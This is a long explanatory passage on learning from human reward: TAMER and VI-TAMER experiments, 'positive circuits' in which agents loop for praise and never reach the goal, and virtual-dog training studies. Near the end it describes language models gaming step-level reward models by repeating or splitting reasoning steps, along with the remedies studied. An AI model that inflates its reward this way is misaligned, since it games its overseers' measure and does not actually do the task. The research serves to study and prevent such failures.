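The researchers assumed a delay of between 0.2 and 4 seconds. At about 20 frames a second, a single press could apply to about 76 steps, each with a weight of about 0.013. This matches feedback to actions much less precisely than in Mountain Car, but Bowling is a slower game. The player moves up or down to line up the throw, releases the ball and can make it spin once on its way to the pins.

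Warnell and colleagues stored every signal and trained the agent on old and new ones alike, so praise for a clumsy throw in the first minute could still influence the agent in the last. That may matter little in a 15-minute session with a fixed task, but it makes the agent less able than the earlier algorithm to adapt to a trainer who becomes more demanding.

Nine people trained Deep TAMER agents. Each played two games of Bowling, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes, and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes, usually with about 1,000 feedback signals. Another five people followed the same procedure with the original TAMER, which failed to learn a useful policy from the pixels.

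After 7 minutes, the average Deep TAMER agent was scoring more than the trainers had averaged in their own games, and after 15 minutes it outscored a professional game tester. Six of the nine agents ended up better than the person who had trained them. Deep reinforcement learning programs that learned from the game score had scored only 35 to 70 points out of a possible 270, even after days of training.

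The agents beat their own trainers, which supports the old argument for human reward that people can judge a performance they could not give. Each trainer's score came from only two games, so the agents were beating beginners, but the professional tester's score is a harder comparison. The gap between Deep TAMER and the programs that learned from the score also fits Knox and Stone's account of credit assignment. A trainer can approve of the aim before the throw, but Bowling's score changes only after the ball has reached the pins. Warnell and colleagues thought this was probably why the other programs failed.

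However, they chose Bowling because it was hard for those programs, and human feedback would have had less of an advantage in a game with more frequent points. The experiment also covered only one game and nine trainers, so it is weak evidence of how widely the method works. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) reports that later studies found Deep TAMER struggled in more complex three-dimensional environments.

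### A policy without a goal

Like any agent with a discount factor of 0, a TAMER agent needs its trainer to micromanage it. Knox and Stone describe a simple reward function that gives 0 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other move. In Kermitbot's maze, an agent with a high discount factor could find the shortest route from this reward alone. For a TAMER agent it is nearly useless, because all the moves get the same −1 in every cell except the one next to the water. The trainer has to favour the correct move in each cell on the route.

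A model that generalizes well reduces the trainer's work. In Tetris, the agent applied what it learned from a few hundred placements to boards it had never seen. But it learned which moves the trainer preferred without learning their purpose. If someone blocked a corridor that the trainer had taught Kermitbot to use, the robot's TAMER agent would keep trying to drive through it until the trainer came back and punished the attempts.

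For some tasks this hardly matters. Knox and colleagues used the same TAMER algorithm to teach the humanoid robot Nexi five behaviours. The robot sensed only the distance and direction of an object that the trainer moved around the room, and it could turn left, turn right, go forward or stay still. Three of the behaviours were approaching the object and stopping just in front of it, turning away from it, and stopping at a comfortable distance for conversation. Each behaviour is a rule about what to do when the object is in a certain place, and a trainer can convey such a rule by labelling actions. Teaching the robot to approach the object took about 27 minutes of active training. Knox was the only trainer, so the study did not test how easily other people could teach the robot.

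Most of Nexi's failed sessions came from a mismatch between what the trainer saw and what the robot's sensors recorded. When the object moved out of the cameras' range, the robot kept using the object's last known position. The trainer then rewarded or punished the robot based on where the object actually was, but the program recorded that feedback against the old position. The researchers added an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object. They also made each action last at least 1.5 seconds, because the robot took a moment to start moving and the trainer's signals could otherwise be applied to the wrong action.

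Better sensors can correct wrong labels, but even correct labels do not give the agent a goal. Knox and Stone (2013) therefore kept TAMER's model of the trainer and added planning, so that the agent could also learn where the trainer wanted it to end up. They described this version, VI-TAMER, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*.

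## Agents that circle for reward instead of reaching the goal

An agent that plans ahead has to add up rewards, so making TAMER plan ahead means treating the trainer's predicted approval as reward again. A robot that can repeatedly earn approval by walking in circles may then earn more that way than by finishing the task, a problem the original TAMER avoids.

Suppose Kermitbot is standing next to the water. It can step in, which earns 10 and ends the episode, or it can circle through the nearby cells, where the trainer likes enough of its moves to give it an average of 0.5 a step. Circling forever is worth

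0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5/(1 − γ)

Circling is worth 5 if γ is 0.9 and 10 if γ is 0.95, the same as reaching the water. At any higher γ, the robot earns more by circling. If γ is 0.99, circling is worth 50, so at one point per press the trainer would have to press the reward key more than 50 times for the last move to outweigh it. If γ is 1, no number of presses is enough, because the value of circling is infinite and the reward for reaching the water is finite.

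In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone called these loops positive circuits. A positive circuit is any behaviour that the agent can repeat indefinitely and that earns more human reward than punishment each time. For example, a trainer who gives 1 for a step forward and −0.5 for the step back gives the agent a total of 0.5 for every round trip. Work on potential-based shaping, a way of adding reward without changing which policies are best, had described such loops in the 1990s, but Knox and Stone knew of nobody who had connected them with human trainers.

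### Why it matters that an episode ends

In this example, the agent earns more reward by circling than by going to the water, partly because it gets no further reward once it reaches the water. Adding a constant to every reward shows this effect most clearly.

Suppose a program gives Kermitbot −1 for every move and γ is 1. A 19-move route to the water earns −19 and a 30-move route earns −30, so the shorter one is better. If the program adds 1 to every reward, both routes earn 0. If it adds 2, they earn 19 and 30, and the robot does best by never arriving. In general, adding a constant c to every reward adds cT to the return of a T-step episode, so a positive constant favours longer episodes. In *Reward Centering* (2024), Naik, Wan and colleagues use a similar grid to warn designers against subtracting the average reward in episodic tasks. Every move there earns −1, so subtracting the average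 makes every reward 0 and all policies equally good.

In a continuing task, no policy can make the rewards stop. With γ below 1, the constant adds the same amount to the return of every policy:

c + cγ + cγ² + … = c/(1 − γ)

The ranking of the policies therefore stays the same. If a trainer rewards everything slightly too generously, the agent's best behavior changes in an episodic task but not in a continuing one. Real trainers are more generous about some things than others, though, so a continuing agent could still get stuck in a place where the trainer gives unusually high rewards.

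### Generous trainers and short-sighted agents

Positive circuits matter because trainers tend to reward more than they punish. Among Sophie's trainers, 69.8 per cent of rewards were positive. Knox and Stone looked for the same bias in people training TAMER agents, comparing total reward with total punishment in the existing records of 27 people who had taught Tetris and 19 who had taught Mountain Car. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more reward than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts.

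Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more reward than punishment even though their agents could not clear ten lines a game, and many of these agents averaged less than one. But everyone in this group was training a myopic agent, which excess reward does little to harm, so the records cannot show whether the same people would have become stricter with an agent that went round in circles.

Earlier designers had mostly built agents that gave little weight to future reward, but nobody had remarked on it. Knox and Stone collected the discount factors from previous projects, getting some by email because they were unpublished. Besides Cobot's 0.7 and Sophie's 0.75, they found three projects that had used 0.75 or 0.9. The prosthetic arm used 0.99, but its steps were so short that it still discounted reward quickly in real time. TAMER used 0, the lowest possible value.

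Knox and Stone suspected that the positivity of human reward caused this pattern. Designers may have found by trial and error that higher values failed, but a list of their final values doesn't show which others they tried.

### The same trainers at different discount factors

To test the idea, Knox and Stone froze the 19 reward models that people had created by training Mountain Car agents. They then trained new agents to maximize each model's predicted reward at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. The agents used a version of Sarsa that also searched up to three steps ahead. Each agent practised for 4,000 episodes, and an episode stopped after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top of the hill.

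With a discount factor (γ) of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance over the last 500 episodes, in which the car never reached the top. With γ at 0.99, 18 of the models did equally badly. Average performance was best at low discount factors and got worse as γ rose.

The agents had learned to collect reward very well. For all 19 models, the agent earned more predicted reward per episode with γ at 1 than with γ at 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents with γ at 1, and each drove through roughly the same circuit until time ran out. The most telling evidence is that the agents drove well at first, for a period that varied from model to model, then dropped quickly to the worst possible score. This fits an agent that discovers a positive circuit partway through practice, since a slow learner would have started badly and improved.

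Because the models were frozen, only the discount factor changed, which makes the comparison unusually clean. But the trainers also could not respond to how the agents behaved. They had given their feedback to a myopic agent, and someone watching a car circle in the valley might have started punishing it. Knox and Stone therefore needed an experiment in which people trained far-sighted agents live.

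### VI-TAMER

They built an agent for this, which they later named VI-TAMER. It combines TAMER's model of the trainer with value iteration, a standard planning method. The agent needs a map of where each move leads, but it learns about reward only from the trainer.

As the trainer presses the keys, TAMER updates Ĥ(s, a), the predicted reward for each move in each cell. Meanwhile, the planner keeps a value V(s) for each cell and repeatedly updates it:

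V(s) ← max [Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′)]

Here s′ is the cell that move a leads to, and the maximum is over the four possible moves. The robot picks the move with the highest Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′). At γ = 0 the second term disappears and the robot behaves like an ordinary TAMER agent.

Suppose the model predicts a reward of 1 for stepping into the water and 0 for everything else, γ is 0.99 and all the values start at 0. The first update gives the cell next to the water a value of 1. The cell before it then gets 0.99, the one before that 0.98, and so on back to the start. VI-TAMER updated all 30 cells of the maze every 20 milliseconds, or about 40 times during each of Kermitbot's moves. A predicted reward at the water could therefore raise the value of the starting cell, 19 moves away, in less than half the time the robot took to make one move.

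Because of this speed, the robot almost always followed the best policy for its current reward model, so if it failed to reach the water, Knox and Stone could rule out slow learning and attribute the failure to what the robot was trying to maximize.

### Trainers who learned to punish

Knox and Stone randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to train Kermitbot with γ at 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. After removing unusable records, they had 42 trainers, seven to ten at each setting. Training ended when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

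Success fell steadily as the discount factor γ rose. Significantly more agents reached the water all five times at γ = 0 than at γ = 1 (p = 0.0006) or γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03), but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 was not significant. The groups were too small to show exactly at which discount factor success begins to fall. Agents still failed more often at high discount factors even when people could respond to them.

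Within each group, the robots that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of reward to punishment than the ones that did. One would normally expect the opposite, since people have more to praise when a robot is succeeding. The highest ratio at which any trainer succeeded also fell as γ rose, that is, as the agents became more far-sighted.

Some trainers seem to have worked this out. Everyone gave more reward than punishment when γ was 0, but most gave more punishment when it was 0.99 or 1. One trainer in the 0.9 group reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." People can evidently adapt to a far-sighted agent, but doing so is unnatural and many did not manage it.

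Because the maze had only 30 cells, Knox and Stone could check each finished reward model for positive circuits. They found at least one in 35 of the 42 models. Half of the trainers who gave more punishment than reward had still created one, since a trainer can punish more overall and still give more reward than punishment in one part of the maze. The seven trainers whose models had no positive circuit all gave less than 0.63 points of reward for every point of punishment, and none of them was in the γ = 0 group.

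All ten models trained with a discount factor (γ) of 0 contained positive circuits, which are loops of behavior that earn net positive reward, yet this group had the best results. The circuits did no harm because an agent with γ at 0 considers only the immediate reward, not the total it would earn by repeating the loop.

### Making the water a way back to the start

In the continuing version of the maze, Kermitbot goes back to the start after reaching the water. This version keeps the return but removes the penalty for finishing.

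In the example at the beginning of this section, stepping into the water earned 10 and circling was worth 50 with γ at 0.99. If the robot can now return to the start and collect the 10 again every 19 moves, stepping in is worth about 57.5, even if nothing else on the route earns reward. The whole route is then also a circuit with positive total reward, and the robot only has to find the circuit worth the most. That should be the route to the water if the trainer rewards most of the correct moves and punishes backtracking.

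Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment with this one change and a larger group of 107 trainers. Success no longer fell as γ rose to 0.99. The 0.99 group did best, with 19 of its 23 agents reaching the water five times, compared with 14 of 20 at 0.9. The differences between the groups from 0 to 0.99 were not statistically significant, so this is evidence that raising γ to 0.99 no longer hurt training, but not that it helped. At γ = 1, only 12 of 23 agents succeeded. Designers normally avoid that setting in continuing tasks because rewards that go on forever add up to infinity, leaving the agent no good way to compare the totals.

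The link between generous feedback and failure also disappeared when γ was 0.9 or below. At those values, the more successful agents had received a higher ratio of reward to punishment, as one would expect if trainers were rewarding good behavior.

Knox and Stone ran the episodic and continuing experiments at different times, so the two groups of workers may have differed. The myopic agents (γ = 0) are a useful check, because ending the episode makes no difference to them. They did slightly worse in the continuing experiment, but not significantly. If the workers in that experiment were weaker trainers, the comparison understates the improvement at high discount factors.

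### What the far-sighted agents had learned

Designers would need another reason to use agents with γ at 0.99 if these were no easier to train than myopic ones. To find one, Knox and Stone tested what the successful agents could do when something changed.

The agents may not have learned about the goal through foresight alone. Participants described strategies closer to rewarding every move along a chosen route and punishing all others, which teaches the route but not the goal.

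Knox and Stone first placed the trained agents in ten cells off the shortest route and gave them 100 steps to reach the water. Agents trained with a higher discount factor (γ) succeeded more often, and 18 of the 19 successful agents from the 0.99 group found the water from all ten cells. Knox and Stone point out that this test has a weakness, because agents with different discount factors may have wandered into these cells more or less often during training, so some may have had direct feedback about what to do there.

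Knox and Stone then put an obstacle on the route, two cells before the water. The agents had never received feedback on moving into an obstacle there, so the researchers set the predicted reward for those moves to 0. To succeed, an agent had to find another way to the water within 100 steps.

| Discount factor in training | Successfully trained agents | Agents that got round the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
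| Below 0.9 | not given | 0 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 19 | 9 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 |

The myopic agents failed, as expected. Of the 19 agents with γ at 0.99, only nine found the detour, although all 19 had the same planner and could follow the original route. The difference must lie in the rewards they had received. Probably some trainers had made the water itself valuable, while others had mostly rewarded the robot for following the corridor, so that walking up and down the remaining part of it was still attractive.

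The maze experiment could not test whether a far-sighted agent might find a better route than its trainer knew, because the trainers could see the whole map and had already steered the robot to the water themselves.

### Why punishing every move is not a safe repair

Instead of converting the task, the program could break a positive circuit by making every human reward negative. No loop could then have a positive total, and the robot would have an incentive to end the episode as soon as possible. This works in a maze where the only ending is the water, but fails if there is a worse ending closer by.

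Suppose every move earns −1, there is no discounting (γ = 1), and the robot can fall into a pit after 5 moves or reach the water after 19. Its total reward is −5 for the pit and −19 for the water, so it should head for the pit. A designer who makes all rewards negative assumes that every ending is good, and the trainer can no longer teach the robot that some endings are bad.

Researchers who teach agents from demonstrations have found biases both towards prolonging episodes and towards ending them. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the tendency to loop for positive reward "survival bias" and shows how it can keep an agent from completing its task. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small tests for learning algorithms, includes a task in which the agent can either move between two states until time runs out or end the episode early.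 Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards ending episodes scores very well in the negative version and very badly in the positive one, although it has learned nothing about either.

Knox and Stone added a pit to Kermitbot's maze, closer to the start than the water, and told trainers to keep the robot out of it. They fixed γ at 0.99 and randomly assigned trainers to the episodic or the continuing version. With VI-TAMER, agents in the continuing version were far more likely to reach the water ten times (p < 0.0001). This comparison is stronger evidence for the continuing version than the one between the earlier experiments, because both groups of trainers came from the same pool at the same time.

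The study did not require anyone to give only punishment, so the claim that this strategy leads the agent to the pit is based on arithmetic. Knox and Stone did find that switching from the episodic to the continuing version had less effect on how much people rewarded and punished when the task included the pit. They suspected that, with the pit, trainers of episodic agents could no longer succeed by punishing everything.

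They also considered giving the agent an imaginary stream of positive reward after it reached the goal. This would make finishing more attractive, and they thought it might be closer to how animals experience success, since finishing one activity frees an animal to start another. They did not test this idea separately. The continuing version has much the same effect, because the value of reaching the water includes all the reward the agent expects after going back to the start.

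### When the agent cannot update the whole map

VI-TAMER could re-evaluate all 30 cells dozens of times between moves. That would be impossible in a larger task, and most learning algorithms mainly evaluate situations close to the agent's current one. Knox and Stone wanted to know whether the continuing version would still help an agent limited in this way.

Another version, aVI-TAMER, planned by imagining sequences of up to 40 moves from the robot's current cell. It chose the sequences with Upper Confidence Trees, a search method from computer Go that favours moves that look promising or that it has tried less often. Cells within a few moves of the robot got many updates, and distant cells got few or none.

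In the continuing maze with γ at 0.99, this made training much harder. Half of the VI-TAMER agents first reached the water within 70 steps, compared with 250 steps for aVI-TAMER. Fewer aVI-TAMER agents reached it ten times (p = 0.0001). Knox and Stone found no significant difference in aVI-TAMER's overall success between the continuing and episodic versions of the maze.

Their explanation again involves generous trainers. Every cell starts with a value of 0. Once the trainer has praised the robot, the cells around it have positive values, while those not yet updated remain at 0. The robot therefore stays in the familiar area, where further praise raises the values even more. The cells near the water remain at 0 because the trainer cannot reward the robot there until it goes there.

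Maps of the learned values support this account, since many cells far from the robot's path had not been updated. VI-TAMER also made several times as many updates per move, but Knox and Stone doubted that this explained the gap. The number of possible sequences grows about fourfold with each extra move, so four times as many updates would have let the agent search less than one move deeper.

The continuing version helped the local agent a little. Of the 11 agents that had completed the maze in the minimum number of moves early in training, four later got worse, compared with seven of nine in the episodic version, though the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Knox and Stone suggest that people gave more reward after a perfect run, which would make long episodes more attractive to an episodic agent.

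The results in Mountain Car were more encouraging. Knox and Stone reran the experiment with the 19 frozen reward models and the same Sarsa agent, which also updates mainly the states it visits, but now the car went back to the start whenever it reached the top. With γ at 0.3 or above, the agent performed significantly better than in the episodic version, by 153 steps per episode when γ was 0.99. But performance still declined as γ rose beyond 0.7 and was especially poor above 0.9. These agents had some advantages over Kermitbot, because their reward models already covered complete trips to the goal and they sometimes explored at random, but they still could not make good use of foresight.

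Better planning can make an agent worse at its task if it has the wrong objective. In the episodic version of the maze with the pit, where positive circuits are most dangerous, aVI-TAMER reached the water ten times more often than VI-TAMER did (p = 0.04). Knox and Stone suspected that aVI-TAMER, the weaker planner, was less likely to discover the circuits.

### Starting values and average reward

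Starting every value high, so that unknown cells look attractive, encourages exploration in ordinary reinforcement learning but works badly with a human trainer. The agent would try everything, including moves the trainer had discouraged, and would seem unable to learn. The trainer's reward model also changes after every few key presses. If the agent resets its values each time, it loses what it has worked out, and if it sets them high only once, the effect on exploration soon fades.

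In their later article, Knox and Stone were more hopeful about a mild version, in which the agent would first assume that unknown moves earn roughly the average reward. They left this for future work.

*Reward Centering* gives some support to their idea. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the ranking of policies in a continuing task, but the agent still has to learn how much the constant adds to the value of each state. If γ is 0.99, an extra reward of 1 per step adds 100 to every value, and an agent whose values start at 0 has to learn that extra 100 separately for each state. Naik and colleagues added constants from −8 to 8 to the rewards in a simulated job queue and found that the progress of ordinary Q-learning varied greatly with the constant. When the agent kept a running estimate of the average reward and subtracted it, the constants made almost no difference. *An Empirical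 Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) found that the same method removed the harm from large constants for agents with deep neural networks.

Both studies used programmed rewards. With a human trainer, the method should remove the part of the trainer's generosity that is the same everywhere, which makes every familiar cell look better than every unknown one. An agent could still settle where the trainer is more generous than elsewhere, and the method cannot safely be used in episodic tasks.

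### Loops in other learned rewards

Any reward that an agent can collect repeatedly may create a positive circuit, even when no person is pressing keys to give it. Reward models that learn from pairwise comparisons are vulnerable to this because comparing clips of equal length doesn't determine the constant part of the reward at each step. If a person prefers one clip of behaviour to another, the model learns to give the first a higher total, but adding 5 to every step of both clips would fit that preference equally well. In an episodic task, this constant can determine whether the agent gets more reward by finishing or by continuing.

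Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, tested this in 90 small grid worlds, with a program supplying the preferences. They compared an agent that maximized the undiscounted sum of the model's learned ratings with one that took the highest-rated action in each state. They predicted that when the best loop had a positive total, the first agent would do worse on tasks that called for finishing and better on tasks that called for carrying on. The two agents performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs, and 73 of those fitted the prediction, so loops explained nearly all the differences.

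One partial remedy is to extend the comparisons to what happens after an episode ends and fix the reward there at 0, which gives the other rewards a reference point. Another is to make all episodes the same length. The experiments in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) removed variable-length episodes because their endings gave the agent information about the task that was supposed to come only from people.

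Language models can also circle for reward when a separate model scores each step of their reasoning. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that they can earn very high returns by repeating unnecessary steps. One of its remedies caps the scores so that most steps earn 0 and only bad ones count, which is close to making all rewards negative. Another uses the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps as the reward. The scores in between cancel out, so adding steps earns nothing extra. In *ScalePRM* (2025), models split simple operations into many tiny steps, which raised the proportion of steps marked correct. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct defence, which subtracts 0.3 from the reward if the model goes round in circles without reaching the right answer. This penalty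 depends on recognizing the loop, which is easier in a written solution than in the behaviour of a robot whose designer does not know the task.

### What Knox and Stone recommended

If a trainer might want to teach a task with a goal, Knox and Stone recommend that the agent either learn myopically or experience the task as continuing, even when the task naturally ends. For practical applications at the time, they preferred myopic learning because a realistic task would be too large to update all at once. They thought research should pursue far-sighted agents in continuing tasks, because only those agents had shown signs of learning what the trainer wanted to achieve.

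The evidence came from a 30-cell maze and a simulated car, and the researchers warned that other tasks, algorithms, instructions or ways of giving reward might produce different results. For example, if a program gave punishment more weight than reward, the same presses would create fewer positive circuits. Using live scores directly as reward does not always lead to circling. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) cites more recent experiments in which an agent trained this way did very well on difficult visual tasks.

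In 2012, before they tried the continuing maze, Knox and Stone had gone further. They wrote that if γ = 0 turned out to be the best setting in general, researchers might have to stop calling the signal "human reward", since it would not be working as reward does in reinforcement learning. VI-TAMER's success in the continuing maze weakens that argument, because its agent treated the signal as reward and usually reached the water. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) still takes the loops as a reason to interpret the signal as a comment on the agent's behaviour rather than as reward.

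## Training a virtual dog: incentive or message

Knox and Stone treated positive circuits as a fault for designers to work around. Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), used the same circuits to find out what people mean by a reward. When parents give a child a sticker for using the toilet, the sticker may be an incentive, because she likes stickers and will use the toilet again to get another. It may also be a message, because she knows that stickers have to be earned, so using the toilet must be right. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), studied the question further by having people train live learning algorithms.

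### Two learners and one loop

Each hypothesis corresponds to a kind of learner that the trainer might have in mind. A reward-maximizing learner adds up feedback as a return and picks the action with the highest Q(s, a), as Sophie did. An action-signalling learner assumes that the trainer has a target policy, written π*, and treats each signal as evidence about which policy it is. After a history h of states, actions and signals f, Bayes' rule gives

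P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

P(π*) is the probability the learner gave policy π* before any feedback. Each other term is the probability that a trainer whose target was π* would have sent that signal. For each action, the learner then adds up the probabilities of all the policies that recommend it, and it takes the action with the highest total.

In the 2019 experiments, signals ranged from −1 to 1. The learner took the likelihood of a signal f to be 1/(1 + e^(−2f)) if the action was correct and 1/(1 + e^(2f)) if it wasn't. Suppose a dog can go up or right, and the learner considers both equally likely to be correct. The dog goes up and gets praise, worth 0.5. The likelihood of that signal is 0.73 if "up" is correct and 0.27 if it isn't, so the probability that "up" is correct rises from 0.5 to 0.73. Praise for going up a second time raises it to 0.88.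 The learner treats praise only as evidence about which move is correct, so it gains nothing by going back to collect more.

The experiments used a three-by-three garden of tiles. The dog starts at the bottom left and has to reach a house at the top right by walking up the left side and along the top, which takes four moves. The other four tiles are flowerbeds. Suppose the trainer praises every correct move, including a move out of the flowerbeds, and scolds every incorrect one, with praise worth 0.5 and a scolding −0.5. Walking home earns 2 and ends the day. But the dog can also go up twice, right, down twice through the flowerbeds, and left to the start. Each lap earns four praises and two scoldings, a total of +1, so a far-sighted reward maximizer will do laps before it goes home, and may never go home. An action-signalling learner that receives the same feedback learns the route to the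 house.

A trainer who meant rewards as incentives could easily prevent such loops by rewarding the dog only when it arrives or by punishing it more harshly for entering the flowerbeds. If people create the loops anyway, they probably don't think of the dog as a learner that adds up its rewards.

### Judging one move at a time

In the first experiment, 39 Mechanical Turk workers trained 24 virtual dogs. Each dog made only one move, so trainers could not react to its history, and together the dogs covered every possible move on the grid. After each move, the trainer set a slider that ran from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise marked in between.

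Of the 39 people, 36 gave feedback that added up to more than zero around the six-move loop, with an average of +1.20. The total was positive because of which moves people rewarded, not because they were generous overall. Trainers usually give more reward than punishment, but here the average over all 24 moves was −0.03. The slider made people judge every move, good or bad, whereas someone training a robot sees only the moves it chooses.

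One worry about the slider is that scolding and praise are messages, while shocks and treats are closer to punishment and reward. Ho and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 80 people. Half could give only a shock, a tap, a rub or a biscuit, and the other half could give only milder or stronger scolding or praise. The feedback contained at least one profitable loop for 36 of the 40 people in the first group and 35 of the 40 in the second, so people used shocks and treats in much the same way as scolding and praise.

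The trainers differed in what they rewarded and punished. When Ho and colleagues grouped the original 39 trainers by the similarity of their responses, 17 had rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 had judged the tile instead of the move, rewarding any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house, and punishing any step into the flowerbeds. The researchers called this "state training". Twelve of these 17 had mentioned the house when describing the task, so most had understood what the dog was supposed to learn. The remaining five trainers fitted neither group. Only one of the 39 gave feedback that would have suited an agent that maximizes reward.

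State training produces an even worse loop, because the dog can walk to and fro on the path and never be punished. State training doesn't fit the researchers' model of messages either, because an action-signalling learner would take praise for walking back down the path as evidence that walking back was correct. Ho and colleagues suggest that these trainers may have been teaching "stay on the path" as a first lesson, or may have assumed that the dog could already tell path from flowerbed. Their praise could still have been a message about places. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the view that trainers give incentives to a far-sighted dog than it is for any particular account of what their messages mean.

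### A dog that improves

Real trainers usually work with one animal and see it improve. In the second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog for eight "game days" of up to six moves each. The dog's moves were programmed in advance: it wandered at random for the first two days, was perfect on the sixth and seventh, and walked the profitable loop on the eighth. The trainers believed that their bonus depended on how well the dog would later do by itself, and all of them thought it had responded to their feedback at least a little. On the last day, 24 of the 37 gave the loop more reward than punishment, and the average total was +0.67.

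Rewards for correct steps shrank over the days but stayed positive. To see whether they would disappear, Ho and colleagues had 41 people train a dog that behaved perfectly for seven days before walking the loop. By then, people still rewarded the correct steps in the loop, but the average total for the loop was +0.19, not significantly different from zero.

Neither hypothesis easily explains why the rewards shrank. If a reward means "correct", it should not fade, since a step is as correct on the eleventh day as on the fifth. A trainer using incentives has a reason to cut rewards along the way, but no reason to take a week to do it when responding more harshly to steps into the flowerbeds would eliminate the loop at once. The 2015 paper suggests that some trainers were weaning the dog off rewards. The trainers could tell how well it was doing, because their daily ratings of its ability closely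 followed the programmed level, with an average correlation of 0.93. Perhaps they rewarded a step less once the dog had mastered it, which is the assumption behind COACH.

### Teaching live algorithms

A programmed dog cannot exploit a loop, so its trainers never saw the consequences of their feedback. In the third set of experiments, Ho and colleagues replaced it with six learning algorithms and recruited 180 people for each of three versions of the task. Of the four algorithms that maximized reward, two used a form of Q-learning, and two had a map of the garden and planned with value iteration, as Kermitbot did. One of each pair started with high value estimates for every action, which made it explore more.

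The other two algorithms were action-signalling learners. The first began by treating all 2,592 possible policies as equally likely targets. The second considered only the 398 policies that would be best under some rating of each tile as good, bad or neutral to stand on.

The researchers first used simulated trainers to check that the task could be taught in the ten days allowed. A trainer that rewarded the dog only for reaching the house, and punished it for entering the flowerbeds or walking backwards, eventually taught all six algorithms the full route.

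Human trainers got all six to keep mostly to the path, but only the action-signalling learners went into the house consistently. The reward maximizers stayed outside and collected praise. In all three versions, people had less success overall with the planners, which were better at maximizing reward, than with the Q-learners. Having the dog sometimes move at random made little difference. The pattern also held when the learner was a four-year-old boy called Alex, who had to cross the house in muddy shoes without stepping on the white carpet.

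The trainers could have removed the loops by giving less reward for the steps before the house, but on average they rewarded those steps as much when training a reward maximizer as when training an action-signalling learner. In the first version, they even gave the planners slightly more reward than the Q-learners.

This seems to contradict Knox and Stone, who found that most trainers gave more punishment than reward when Kermitbot was far-sighted, but the two studies measured different things. Knox and Stone compared total punishment with total reward, and a robot that goes round in circles gives its trainer more to punish. Ho and colleagues compared rewards for the same correct steps, so a change in the learner's behaviour affected their result less. Their measure leaves out punishment, but any punishment people gave was not enough to stop the reward maximizers from looping.

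### Short-sighted dogs and short-sighted trainers

People may have created loops because they expected the dog to be short-sighted. A treat for each correct step is a good incentive for a learner with a discount factor of 0, and loops do no harm. The 2015 paper acknowledges that its two learners behave identically in this case. The loops alone therefore cannot show whether a trainer is sending messages or offering incentives.

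Ho and colleagues therefore asked the trainers whether a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises, the feedback an ideal signaller would give around the loop, or no feedback at all. Of the trainers, 92 per cent said that the dog would prefer the feedback. The 2019 paper used a stricter standard, under which a loop through the flowerbeds counted only if the trainer's own answers implied that the dog would find it worthwhile. Even so, 36 of the original 39 trainers had created at least one of five loops. The researchers also calculated how a reward maximizer would respond to each trainer's feedback. With γ at 0.99, it would have gone in circles for 38 of the 39, and for most trainers it would also have done so over a range of lower values.

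These answers show that people expect a dog to weigh later praise against earlier scolding, but not that they expect it to plan. Someone might think a dog would happily accept the scolding together with the praise, without thinking it would run through a flowerbed to get them.

The live experiments are a better reply, because the trainers watched their dogs go round in circles and kept rewarding them. But the trainers may have been short-sighted themselves. People who judge each move separately, and never connect the dog's wandering with the praise it got a minute earlier, will create loops and leave them in place even if they mean every reward as an incentive. Ho and colleagues argue that people cannot have been guided by reward maximization, since they did worst with the agents that maximized reward best. This argument rules out skilled incentive designers, but clumsy ones would also have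 done worst with those agents.

A more direct test would be to tell some trainers that the dog only wants treats and others that it takes treats as hints, then see whether the first group removes the loops. The 2019 paper leaves open whether people would think in terms of incentives in a different context. It also acknowledges that the two uses may overlap, since a treat probably works as a sign for "correct" partly because dogs like treats.

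Whatever the trainers intended, their feedback suited a learner that treats each signal as a judgment of a single move, and misled one that adds the signals up. TAMER also treats signals one at a time, so the experiments don't show that Bayesian inference works better than TAMER's simpler predictions.

### When the praise stops

Incentives and messages should have different effects once the trainer stops giving them. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If she shares in order to be praised, sharing loses its value to her when he is no longer there, and she eventually stops. If she took the praise as information that sharing is worthwhile, his absence gives her no reason to change her mind, so she keeps sharing and may discover that it wins her friends.

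A learner who treats feedback as information can also draw conclusions about actions nobody has commented on. Suppose a mother scolds her toddler for climbing onto a chair beside a kitchen counter with a shiny knife on it. Climbing the chair is clearly the first step toward getting the knife, so the child can infer that climbing onto the counter and playing with the knife are also wrong.

Ho and colleagues cite an experiment in which children received stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. Three months after the rewards stopped, they were still eating more of it than children who had only been exposed to the vegetable. This fits the idea that children adopt the values behind a reward, though they may simply have got used to the taste by eating it. Ho and colleagues call their evidence circumstantial. Most of it comes from studies of how children imitate adults, and few experiments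 had tested the same abilities with reward and punishment.

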